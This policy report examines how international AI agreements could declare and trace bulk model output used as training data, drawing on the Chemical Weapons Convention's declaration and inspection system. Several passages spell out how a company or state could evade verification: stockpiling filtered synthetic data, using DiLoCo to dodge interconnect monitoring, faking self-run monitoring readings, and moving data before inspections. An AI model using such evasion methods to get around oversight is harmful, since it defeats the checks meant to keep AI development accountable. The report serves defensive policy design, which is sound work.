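# Reporting and Tracing Large-Scale AI Model Output Under International Agreements

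## Why an AI agreement might need to count what models generate

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, but would let people keep using many existing models. Such an agreement could also include reporting and tracing of model output. Companies and states that run large models would record how much text those models produce in bulk, which model produced it, for whom, and where it is stored. They would show these records, in some protected form, to an outside authority. The reason for adding this requirement is that text from one model is useful for training another, and a limit on training does not restrict the production of that text.

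### Models, tokens and training data

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases most of its calculations on that model's published figures. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 binary digits can identify any one of them. The model consists of 405 billion numbers, called parameters, which determine what token it is likely to produce next.

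Training sets those numbers. The model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and a program measures the error and computes a small correction (called a gradient) for every parameter. This cycle repeats, in this case over 15.6 trillion tokens. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Text generated by a model can be used to train a model, in which case it is called synthetic data. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, write that a large portion of the training data of leading models is already synthetic, and they cite a forecast that training sets may outgrow the stock of human-generated data by 2030. Distillation is a special case in which one model trains on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A company can use its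 own model as the teacher, or it can use someone else's through ordinary customer accounts, as Anthropic has accused other companies of doing with its Claude models.

Proposals for record-keeping often use two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash, so a company that hands over a hash today can prove later which file it had. A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, but a valid signature doesn't show that the message is true.

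### How the gap opens

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a treaty that regulates AI training can leave a model's output uncounted. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants superintelligent AI halted until somebody knows how to build it safely. Their draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones alone. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Generating text with a finished model, in any quantity, falls outside this definition because it optimises no parameters. The researchers say that their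 framework aims to prevent training, and that controls on inference, the running of finished models, would require more invasive measures.

A determined company, or a state behind it, could then proceed like this:

1. The agreement takes effect. The company stops its large training runs and goes on selling access to its existing models, which the agreement permits.
2. It sets some of its chips to write text that no customer ordered, for instance worked solutions to programming and mathematics problems, and throws away the ones that fail an automatic check.
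3. It stores the rest. This takes very little room: at 17 binary digits per token, as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 come to about 33 terabytes, a few hard drives' worth.
4. Somebody trains on the stored text. That might be the same company after the agreement lapses, a partner in a country that never signed, or a small group of chips that stays under the threshold.

A rough calculation illustrates the last of these. Under a common rule of thumb, which Scher and Thiergart also use, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore train on roughly 200 billion generated tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP, the point where monitoring begins. At the generation speed they take from Meta's paper (about 1,000 tokens a second from 16 chips), 1,280 chips would produce those tokens in a month. The training could then run in about 18 days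 on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. A model of this size is far from a superintelligence, but both generation and training can stay within the numerical limits, and nobody would have to report either.

The draft touches on this only once, where it lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. Training runs above the monitoring threshold may use only approved methods, so inspectors could object to a way of generating data, at least in runs that large. But the rule sets no limit on how much data those methods may produce.

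Limits on training may not be enough to address stored model output, because a given number of operations doesn't always produce the same capability. If it did, one could argue that the agreement already covers the risk, since stored text harms nobody until someone trains on it. But Scher and colleagues themselves say that the capability of models at a fixed scale of training rises quickly as algorithms and data improve. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress alone cuts the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. Thakur and Hausenloy similarly argue that distilled models weaken the link between computing power and capability that such limits depend on. How much of the improvement comes from generated data is an open question. A model that only imitates another model's raw outputs will probably come close to matching it at best. The worry is greater where someone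 can filter the outputs, keeping the proofs that check and the programs that run, because the stored text is then better than what the original model writes on average.

A state that has spent five years of an agreement stockpiling filtered training data can also move faster when it withdraws than one that starts from nothing. Scher and colleagues discuss this risk for chips and concede that leaving existing hardware in place may make the "breakout time" too short. The same reasoning seems to apply to stockpiled text, which is much easier to keep than chips.

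### Why a cap on bandwidth lets generation through

Verifiers would like to tell training from inference without reading anyone's confidential data. One of the better ideas for doing this is to cap the traffic between groups of chips, though this approach misses some things.

Large training runs split the work among many groups of chips, or pods, each with its own copy of the model. After each batch of text, every pod has to send out its gradients and receive the average of the other pods' gradients. For Llama 3.1, with pods of 128 chips, Scher and Thiergart estimate that this takes roughly 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A pod doing inference only takes in prompts and sends out answers. Even if it spends nearly all its time reading prompts, which is faster than writing answers, it needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less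 than a pod in training.

Developers have found ways to train with far less communication, so Scher and Thiergart allow for pods that exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. That still takes 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest an illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would make this training about a hundred times slower while leaving enough bandwidth for prompts and answers.

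Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested such limits on four chips in two machines. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to their alarm level of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks around 700 kilobytes. They also tried to evade the alarm using DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains alone for 500 steps before the two exchange updates. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the periodic bursts were still far larger than inference traffic and set off the alarm. They acknowledge that anyone could fake the readings in their version, since the monitored company runs the monitoring software on its own machines. Better hardware might fix that.

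No hardware solves the other problem, the generation of training data, because generating data is inference and the cap is designed to allow inference. At 17 bits per token, Scher and Thiergart's cap lets each pod send out about 59,000 tokens a second, roughly seven times what the pod would generate at the speed they assume. That is about 5 billion tokens a day per pod, and compression would raise the figure. A cap low enough to restrict training data would restrict answers to paying customers just as much, because both consist of tokens sent over the same connection.

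Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that the method cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another, and that it does not prevent training that fits inside a single pod. On the figures above, one pod of 128 chips could train the earlier 8-billion-parameter model in a little over two days without sending gradients outside the pod. They add that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones, is mostly inference, with a small amount of conventional training. They leave open how far a cap would hinder it.

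In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the fraction of chips doing inference, would give too little protection against covert development. He considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. His examples include fraud and covert influence campaigns, but bulk generation of training data would also qualify if an agreement restricted it. Metering could not distinguish this from permitted use, because the model is approved and its answers become training data only when someone trains on them, perhaps years later and in another country.

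### Three records, and who has asked for them

If measuring the machines cannot settle the question, the remaining option is to keep records about the text. A declaration is a report to an authority that a generation job took place, giving the number of tokens, the model, the controller and the purpose. A generation job here means a set of model runs under one controller that produces a body of output for one purpose. The declaration would show that a stockpile exists and how big it is. A storage log would then record where the text is kept and who copies, moves or deletes it, so that an inspector could see a dataset heading towards a training cluster. A provenance tag stays with the dataset and identifies the model that produced it, the date and the customer. An inspector who finds text beside a training run could use the tag to learn where it came from.

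The most developed proposal relies on declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing declare their model weights (parameters), training code, and training and usage data. A footnote specifies that "data" includes the prompts people send and the outputs they receive. Organisations would make these declarations through technology that lets a verifier test the material but not take it, and the verifier would have to confirm that the declared outputs were produced as claimed. Because the declarations would cover both a model's outputs and a later model's training data, a verifier could in principle search for those outputs in that data, though the proposed scheme is not built around this comparison.

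They cover only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for multiple months, partly to keep inspectors out of smaller businesses and people's homes. They would therefore miss the earlier example, in which 1,280 chips worked for one month.

Cankaya's paper has the most direct rule on training data. Among the terms that rival states might agree on, he lists a duty to commit every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), along with its intermediate training data, to at least one independent body. To do this, the company gives the body a signed hash and keeps the data itself. In a dispute, the company would have to produce data that matched the hash. This would establish what went into a model, but it would not cover text that is stored but not yet used for training, because the duty begins when training does.

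*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers and vendors report datasets above a certain threshold and that vendors check who their customers are. It also discusses watermarks in model outputs and warns that developers can generate synthetic data covertly. Thakur and Hausenloy later explained that synthetic data is hard to govern through supply-chain rules because the same party may generate the text, process it and train on it. In that case there is no sale for a vendor to report, so the record has to start when the text is generated. This is the argument for declarations over dataset reports.

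Provenance tags resemble many tools in ordinary data management. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes datasheets, structured documents covering how and why someone assembled a dataset, and recommends requiring one for every training dataset in a registry. *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (2024) proposes a "Data Bill of Materials", an inventory of which datasets derive from which others, kept on a shared ledger. Both rely on record-keepers who want their records to be accurate, and neither is meant to deal with a state hiding a stockpile.

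The storage log has the least support of the three. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) has an appendix that lists related items developers might report: their training datasets, the locations of the data centres they use for training runs, and the encryption of stored data. These items describe arrangements at one moment, but a log would have to track copies. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips partly because stored data takes up so little physical space, which makes it harder to account for without being intrusive. That is a reason to doubt that anyone could track the copies.

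No law or draft treaty appears to require a declaration above a set number of generated tokens, though such a clause could easily have gone unnoticed in an annex. The MIRI draft counts training operations, and Baker and colleagues count chips and months.

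## How chemical producers declare their output, and what carries over to AI

Many chemicals that could go into weapons also have ordinary uses in farming, medicine and industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore lets companies make them but requires governments to report how much those companies produce. Inspectors from the treaty's Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit some of the plants to check the reports. Nothing comparable exists for generated text, so the convention is probably the closest working example of what a declaration system for it would involve.

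### Who declares what, and when

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by risk. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the weapons themselves. Schedule 2 covers those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. A catch-all category, "discrete organic chemicals", includes nearly every identifiable carbon compound. Sites that make these in bulk must file declarations because their equipment could also make something more dangerous.

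A chemical company reports its output to its own government, which passes the figures on to the OPCW as the state's own declaration. In Britain, companies send the forms to the national authority for the treaty, which is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. In the United States, they send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The treaty binds only states, so each state needs a domestic law that requires its companies to report.

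The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a guide for national authorities, gives the example of a site that used up 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of a Schedule 2 chemical in a year. Only the chemical itself counts, so the site reports 7.80 tonnes. Its reporting year goes like this:

1. At least 60 days before the year begins, the state declares what the site expects to produce, process or consume.
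2. If the site later plans something extra, such as another Schedule 2 chemical or a larger quantity, the state declares the change at least five days before the work starts.
3. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the state declares what the site actually did.

The forms identify the site and its owner, describe each plant on it, and give the amount of each chemical. They require less detail for less dangerous chemicals. A Schedule 3 producer gives a range instead of an exact quantity, and a site making discrete organic chemicals fills in one form a year with no forecast. Each state also adds up its national totals for Schedules 2 and 3, which include its trade with each partner country but not the names of any companies.

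### Two thresholds

A site can exceed the declaration threshold without being subject to inspection. The declaration figures below come from the OPCW's handbook, and the inspection figures come from the UK government's guide for British companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| What the site handles | Must declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
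|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most sensitive chemicals ("2A*") | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other part A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B chemicals | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, site total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

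The last row is stricter because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. The site in the handbook's example uses 7.80 tonnes of a part B chemical, so it has to declare but won't get a routine inspection. The gap between the thresholds lets the OPCW know about many medium-sized users without having to visit them. Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each of the previous three years and to the plan for the next one, so a company can't avoid inspection by making a lot one year and little the next. Schedule 3 thresholds apply to only one past year. Declared Schedule 1 production facilities are open to inspection at any volume.

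Mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 or part B chemical need no declaration, and for the more sensitive part A chemicals the limit is generally 1%. An earlier edition of the handbook's industry section, the OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), still described the part A limits as under discussion. States agreed on them only in December 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt from the discrete organic rules, and polymers don't count, although the smaller molecules that go into them can. A Schedule 2 or 3 chemical that a plant makes and immediately uses up in the next reaction does count, even if it never leaves the pipes, but the company may calculate the amount instead of measuring it.

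### What inspectors do at the plant

The OPCW picks sites to inspect with an algorithm based on the risk suggested by a site's declaration and the date of its last visit. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 and discrete organic sites get 120 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 24 hours. The team usually has two to four members, who know little about the company's processes beforehand, so the company starts by briefing them.

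The inspectors then walk through the production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment areas. According to a UK government guide, they may also ask what medicines the first-aid staff keep and how the site filters its fume cupboards. The guide gives no reason, but a site secretly making something far more toxic than it declares would presumably need unusual precautions.

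The rest of the work is bookkeeping. For a scheduled chemical, inspectors try to make the following balance:

*opening stock + amount made + amount bought or imported = amount used + amount sold or exported + waste and losses + closing stock*

Inspectors work from invoices, delivery notes, stock counts and the company's accounting software. They check the last three calendar years at a Schedule 2 site, but only the previous year's total at a discrete organic chemical site. Sometimes they also test samples, which the site's staff take while the inspectors watch.

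Inspectors note small errors, such as an outdated address, in their report, and the state corrects them in its next declaration. If they find an undeclared plant or a badly wrong quantity, the state must correct and resubmit its declaration. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors lacked the records to complete the balance or enough access to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. This finding is very rare, and it embarrasses the state because other members may take it as a sign of a violation. In Britain, a company that fails to keep adequate records can face prosecution.

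Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a state suspects an undeclared one, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, reports that no state had requested one by then.

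### How companies protect trade secrets

The declaration system protects confidential information partly by collecting less detail, as with production ranges and national totals. States can also mark each field on a form as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". The OPCW treats an unmarked field as unclassified unless the cover letter or page header indicates otherwise. States deliver confidential declarations through an official representative or a secure electronic system.

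During an inspection, companies can use what the treaty calls managed access. They can remove unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. They can also let inspectors choose a building, a filing cabinet or a set of documents at random, and redact unrelated secrets before showing documents. The company sees the draft report and can ask for changes, and British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives before leaving. The inspectors can't take documents away without the site's full consent. Unauthorised disclosure of what the British authorities learn is generally a crime.

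Under these rules, the company must still prove that it complies. The UK government warns that routine use of managed access will arouse suspicion, and that a site that covers things up must still show that it complies.

### How well it has worked

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. This record suggests that private companies will tolerate foreign inspectors if the rules are clear.

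Declarations often arrive late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states with declarable activities that had submitted their figures for 2024 by 31 March 2026, including 21 that had missed the deadline a year earlier. Seven of the 21 were no more than eight days late, but Kuwait took until 30 March 2026. China, the United States, Germany, India and Japan were on time. For 2025, 66 states with declarable activities met the deadline.

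Missing declarations are more worrying than late ones. According to the OPCW's handbook, states sometimes identify Schedule 2 and 3 sites only after years of operation, and when a known site disappears from the returns, the OPCW can't tell whether production fell below the threshold or somebody forgot to declare it. If the missing site makes discrete organic chemicals, the OPCW assumes that nothing has changed. Some authorities believed that leaving a site off the list removed it, so inspectors travelled to plants that no longer had anything to inspect. Since 2008 the OPCW has asked states to replace the whole list every year. On average they now do this for 99% of sites, and wasted visits have fallen.

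The United States has an extra form for sites that will make no more than 200 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals in 2026. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page asks these sites to submit it by 14 December. Otherwise they might be inspected in early 2027, before the new annual figures reach The Hague.

The treaty also has a cross-check that doesn't require visiting anyone. When a chemical crosses a border, both the exporting and the importing state include it in their national totals, and the OPCW compares the two. If the figures disagree, it writes to both governments and asks them to sort it out. In principle this is a strong check, since hiding a shipment would require two states to cooperate. In practice the figures disagree so often that the handbook calls it "a major issue". Most of the causes it lists are innocent:

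- One country counts a weak mixture and the other doesn't.
- A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January.
- Traders and customs officers don't know the rules, or national law doesn't let the authority collect the data.
- Somebody mistypes a number or confuses units of weight.
- Countries mean different things by "import" and "export".

States agreed on voluntary definitions of import and export in 2008 to deal with the last of these, but national rules still differ. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) says that Britain has no minimum quantity for declaring Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. A British export of 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical could therefore appear in the British figures but be legitimately missing from those of a country that imports less than 30 tonnes in total. National authorities were still discussing mismatches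 when they met in November 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Because a mismatch has so many ordinary explanations, it is weak evidence of cheating.

These figures provide little evidence about governments that lie. The best-known case is Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, which falls under a different part of the treaty from the industry declarations. Syria joined in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. But it could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it documented numerous uses of chemical weapons after Syria joined. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors were still trying to identify what it had left out. The system could establish that the declaration was unreliable, but it could not make the government complete it.

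### A similar rule for generated text

An illustrative rule on the same pattern could read as follows, where N is a volume whose size and unit negotiators would have to choose.

1. **Risk classes.** Output that someone has filtered with an automatic check and kept for training is high-risk. Other stored output from an advanced model is medium-risk. Ordinary answers to customers are low-risk, and providers report only a yearly total for them.
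2. **Declaration.** Anyone who generates more than N of high-risk output in a year declares the amount, the model, the controller and the purpose to a national authority, which informs an international body. The medium-risk threshold is higher.
3. **Timing.** Declarations of past jobs are due by 31 March. Forecasts are due in early November, and notice of an unplanned job five days before it starts.
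4. **Inspection.** A provider becomes open to inspection above ten times the declaration threshold, in any of the last three years or in its plans for the next.
5. **Exemptions.** Datasets that are mostly human-written need no declaration. Output that a training run uses up without storing it still counts.
6. **Transfers.** When a dataset changes hands, the sender and the recipient both declare it.
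7. **Managed access.** Companies may hide material that has nothing to do with the declaration.

The national authority looks like the easiest part to copy. Companies would report to their own government under their own law, and a foreign body would see only a summary. As with chemicals, the system would be about as reliable as the government is honest. The Convention ties each declaration to a plant site, but one company can run a generation job on chips in three countries, and each country's authority might then see an amount below N. The duty to report would therefore have to fall on whoever controls the job, wherever the chips are, and the authorities would have to compare the reports they receive.

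Risk classes could carry over, though they would be harder to define. A laboratory can test for a scheduled chemical, which has a structural formula, but the class of a piece of text would depend on which model wrote it, whether someone filtered it and what they plan to do with it, and a reader may not be able to tell any of this from the text. A list of named models would also go out of date. States first amended the Convention's schedules in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, whereas developers release new models every few months. Defining the classes by a test, such as a model's score on agreed benchmarks, would be better.

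Annual returns are too slow. A job that finished in January 2027 would first appear in a return of past activity on 31 March 2028. Training took only 18 days in the earlier example, so the new model could be more than a year old by then. Forecasts and five-day notices would help if companies filed them. But according to the OPCW's handbook, many notices of extra activity arrive late, and the OPCW often learns of the activity only from the next annual return or an inspection. Monthly returns seem realistic for AI providers, who already count tokens to bill their customers.

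The two thresholds would limit paperwork and inspections, but the gap between them would give less warning than it does for chemicals. A chemical producer that wants to increase its output tenfold will usually need more raw material and often more equipment. An AI provider can move chips from customer service to bulk generation by changing some software, so a job declared at twice N could reach twenty times N in a week. The discrete organic category is useful here because under it, versatile equipment is itself a reason for inspection. An AI rule could go further and open any data centre above a certain number of chips to inspection, whatever it declares. Baker and colleagues propose something similar, based on counting chips and months.

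The mixture exemption should probably not carry over to AI. It makes sense for chemicals because recovering an ingredient at low concentration takes effort and equipment. But a company that mixes its generated text into a much larger human-written dataset can separate the two in minutes if it keeps a list of which files are which. Counting only the generated tokens would be safer. The rule that counts chemicals a plant makes and immediately uses up is more helpful. By analogy, a model's attempts during reinforcement learning would count as output even if the developer never stores them as a dataset, and the developer could calculate their volume from the settings of the run.

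Declarations by both sides of a transfer might work even better for AI output than for chemicals. The sender and the recipient can each compute a hash of the same file, which would mostly remove confusion over units or mixtures. Both would need to compute it before anyone altered the file, since even reformatting changes the hash. The check would also be useful against distillation through customer accounts. If a provider reported sending billions of tokens to a customer that had declared nothing, the authority could ask that customer why. However, the cross-check needs two parties with separate interests, so nobody could contradict the figures of a company that trains on its own output.

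Some of the confidentiality rules, such as reporting ranges instead of exact figures, marking the confidentiality of each field and letting inspectors pick documents at random, need little adaptation for AI. Hiding sensitive items from inspectors is less promising. A chemical company can cover a secret machine and still show how much it produced, but in a data centre the secret and the evidence are often the same text. An inspector who can't read that text may be unable to tell customer answers from training data.

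Inspections are the hardest part of the chemical system to apply to AI. Inspectors can see a chemical plant's tanks, pipes and waste, and much of the plant suits only some kinds of production. An AI company can use the same general-purpose chips to serve customers in the morning and generate training data in the afternoon, and the room looks the same. The balance that inspectors calculate also depends on a chemical being in one place at a time, whereas a company can copy a dataset and keep the original.

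The second problem is that inspectors give notice before they arrive. Five days' warning does relatively little harm to an inspection of a chemical plant, because the company can't easily move the plant. But the 33 terabytes from the earlier example would take only a little over seven hours to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, so even the 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection would leave time to move the data abroad and delete the local copy.

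## Tokens, computation, money or bytes: choosing the unit to report

The illustrative rule above applies to anyone who generates more than N, but it doesn't specify the unit. Choosing a unit was easier for the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a tonne is the same everywhere and two tonnes of a precursor make about twice as much poison as one. Generated text has no comparable unit. Negotiators could count tokens, requests, FLOP, chip time, money or stored bytes, and each would make some stockpiles look large and others small. Ideally, companies could calculate the figure from records they already keep, dishonest ones couldn't easily lower it, and it would rise with the text's value for training, but none of these units meets all three criteria.

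### One job in seven units

Suppose a company has a model like DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, write 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. R1 is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion of them, the active parameters, take part in producing any one token. Each active parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition, a rule of thumb that Epoch AI's *Estimation* also uses. So the job takes:

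*FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens = 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 7.4 × 10^21*

(The six operations for training include computing corrections.) A chip that performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish the job in about 25 million seconds, or 6,900 hours. The table gives the size of the same job in the other units.

| Unit | Size of the job | Who has the figure | An easy way to shrink it |
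|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 100 billion | Provider | Leave out the model's hidden reasoning |
| Tokens read and written | About 460 billion, if prompts are as long as DeepSeek's customers' | Provider | Shorten the prompts |
| Requests | 100 million at 1,000 tokens each, or 2 million at 50,000 | Provider | Ask for many solutions at once |
| FLOP | 7.4 × 10^21 | Anyone who knows the model's size and the token count | Use a more efficient model |
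| Chip-hours | 6,900 in theory, up to 26,000 in practice | Data-centre operator | Buy newer chips |
| Money | $219,000 at DeepSeek's early 2025 price, or about $30,000 in chip rental | Provider, customer, their banks | Generate in-house |
| Stored bytes | 213 gigabytes at 17 bits per token | Whoever runs the storage | Compress the files |

### Why real chips take longer than the arithmetic

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for its whole service over 24 hours in February 2025. The service generated 168 billion tokens and used an average of 226.75 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, which amounts to about 43,500 chip-hours. At that rate, the 100-billion-token job would take 25,900 chip-hours, nearly four times the theoretical figure.

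Part of the difference comes from reading prompts. DeepSeek's models took in 608 billion tokens of prompts that day. The service reused saved work from earlier requests for 342 billion of these and had to process the other 266 billion. At the speeds DeepSeek gives for reading and writing, about 10,900 of the 25,900 chip-hours would go to reading and 15,000 to writing. A job with short prompts would avoid most of the reading.

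That still leaves writing at more than twice the theoretical figure, mainly because of memory access, which the formula ignores. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so at every step the chip fetches parameters from memory and often waits for them. Providers write many answers at once so that each fetch can serve several of them, but Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that this works less well for a mixture of experts. Different answers need different parameters, so a large batch can require the system to load close to all 671 billion, although each token uses only 37 billion. The chips also have to read saved intermediate results for the text so far. At DeepSeek, these covered an average of almost 5,000 tokens for every token written.

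Engineers have since narrowed the gap. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from eight H100 chips. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, report a sustained 2,200 tokens a second on each H200. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* claims the highest figure, more than 30,000 tokens a second from eight of the company's own Blackwell chips.

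| Measurement | Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second | 4,050 | 6,900 |
| DeepSeek's service, writing only | H800 | 1,850 | 15,000 |
| LMSYS | H100 | 2,790 | 10,000 |
| vLLM | H200 | 2,200 | 12,600 |
| NVIDIA | Blackwell | 3,750 | 7,400 |

The last row comes close to the formula partly because a Blackwell chip can do far more than 3 × 10^14 operations a second.

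Chip-hours also depend heavily on how fast each user's answer must arrive. In tests that count tokens read as well as written, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per chip when every user must receive 50 a second, but a peak of 1,376 across all settings tested. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports a peak of 15,868 for that newer chip. A company running a bulk job can use the efficient settings because nobody is waiting for the answers. Moving from H100s to B300s could then cut its declared hours to less than a tenth for the same output. A rule based on chip-hours would therefore need a performance rating for each chip, as US export rules already have.

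One advantage of chip-hours is that someone other than the AI company can often count them, so they could serve as a loose check on a declaration in another unit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 pairs of estimates of training computation, one from each model's design and one from its hardware, which differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The margin for generation is wider. A company could declare 100 billion tokens, cite DeepSeek's record to justify 25,900 chip-hours, and actually generate about 260 billion tokens in those hours at the speed LMSYS reports.

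### What counts as a token

Output tokens would be a convenient unit to report because providers already bill by them, but companies define tokens differently. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and its own vocabulary of common words and fragments. One tokenizer may treat "unbelievable" as a single token while another cuts it into three. Meta reports that its Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so the older tokenizer produces about 24% more tokens from the same text. The gap can be much wider in languages that are rare in the text a developer used to build its vocabulary.

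Two companies with identical stockpiles could therefore file different numbers, and a company just above the threshold could get below it by giving its next model a larger vocabulary. The simplest fix is probably to count the bytes of the finished text, uncompressed and in a standard encoding. Byte counts also treat languages somewhat unevenly (a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter one, though the character carries more meaning), but redesigning the model doesn't change them. Alternatively, the authority could name one public tokenizer for all declarations. Recounting a dataset with it takes little computation because it doesn't require running the model.

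A declaration should include hidden reasoning. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers often charge for all of it but show the customer only the answer or a summary. If reasoning makes up four fifths of the tokens in the example, a company that counts only answers would declare 20 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The reasoning is also some of the most useful text for training another model to reason.

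Counting only output tokens would miss cases where the strong model writes very little. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model partly on preferences. A pool of models answered a set of prompts, a capable model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and the training taught Tülu to prefer the ones with better grades. A company could do the same by having a weak model write 100 billion tokens of solutions and its best model reply "good" or "bad" to each solution. The best model might write only a few hundred million tokens, but its grades would shape the whole dataset. Asking companies to report the tokens each model reads as well as those it writes would expose this.

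A teacher model can also output the probability of every token in its vocabulary instead of only the selected token. This provides much more information per token, so the declaration would have to include the form of the output.

### The token totals that companies and governments publish

Some very large token counts are already public. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, and by October the figure had passed 1.3 quadrillion. China's National Data Administration publishes a figure for national consumption, which rose from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025. So counting tokens is practical even for a whole country, and at least one government that would have to sign an agreement already uses the unit.

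Neither total separates the text that models wrote from the text they read. DeepSeek's models read and wrote 776 billion tokens on the day described above, but only 22% of those were output. If the Chinese total had the same mix, about 6.5 trillion of its 30 trillion tokens would be output, and the 100-billion-token job would be about 1.5% of one day's national output. A job of that size could easily go unnoticed in a national total, so the authority would need figures for individual jobs.

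Companies and officials also publish these numbers to show how fast they are growing, so they have little reason to understate them. Under an agreement with a reporting threshold, the same companies would benefit from reporting a smaller number, and the figures published so far are no evidence of how accurately they would count.

### Requests, users, money and bytes

A request may produce ten tokens or a hundred thousand, so the number of requests is a poor measure of volume. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a related measure called reach. They wrote the study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), but it does not represent the JRC's position. Providers would report how many users send each model more than a set number of requests in a month. The study prefers counting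 users to counting requests because a single user may send a great many requests.

That choice suits the risk they have in mind, a biased model slowly influencing millions of people. For generated data, it gives almost the opposite of what is needed, because a company that extracts 100 billion tokens through one account has a reach of one, while a million people asking for recipes have a reach of a million. The reporting arrangement is still worth copying. Whoever makes a model available would file monthly figures for it, and Röttger and colleagues think most providers already track the data they would need.

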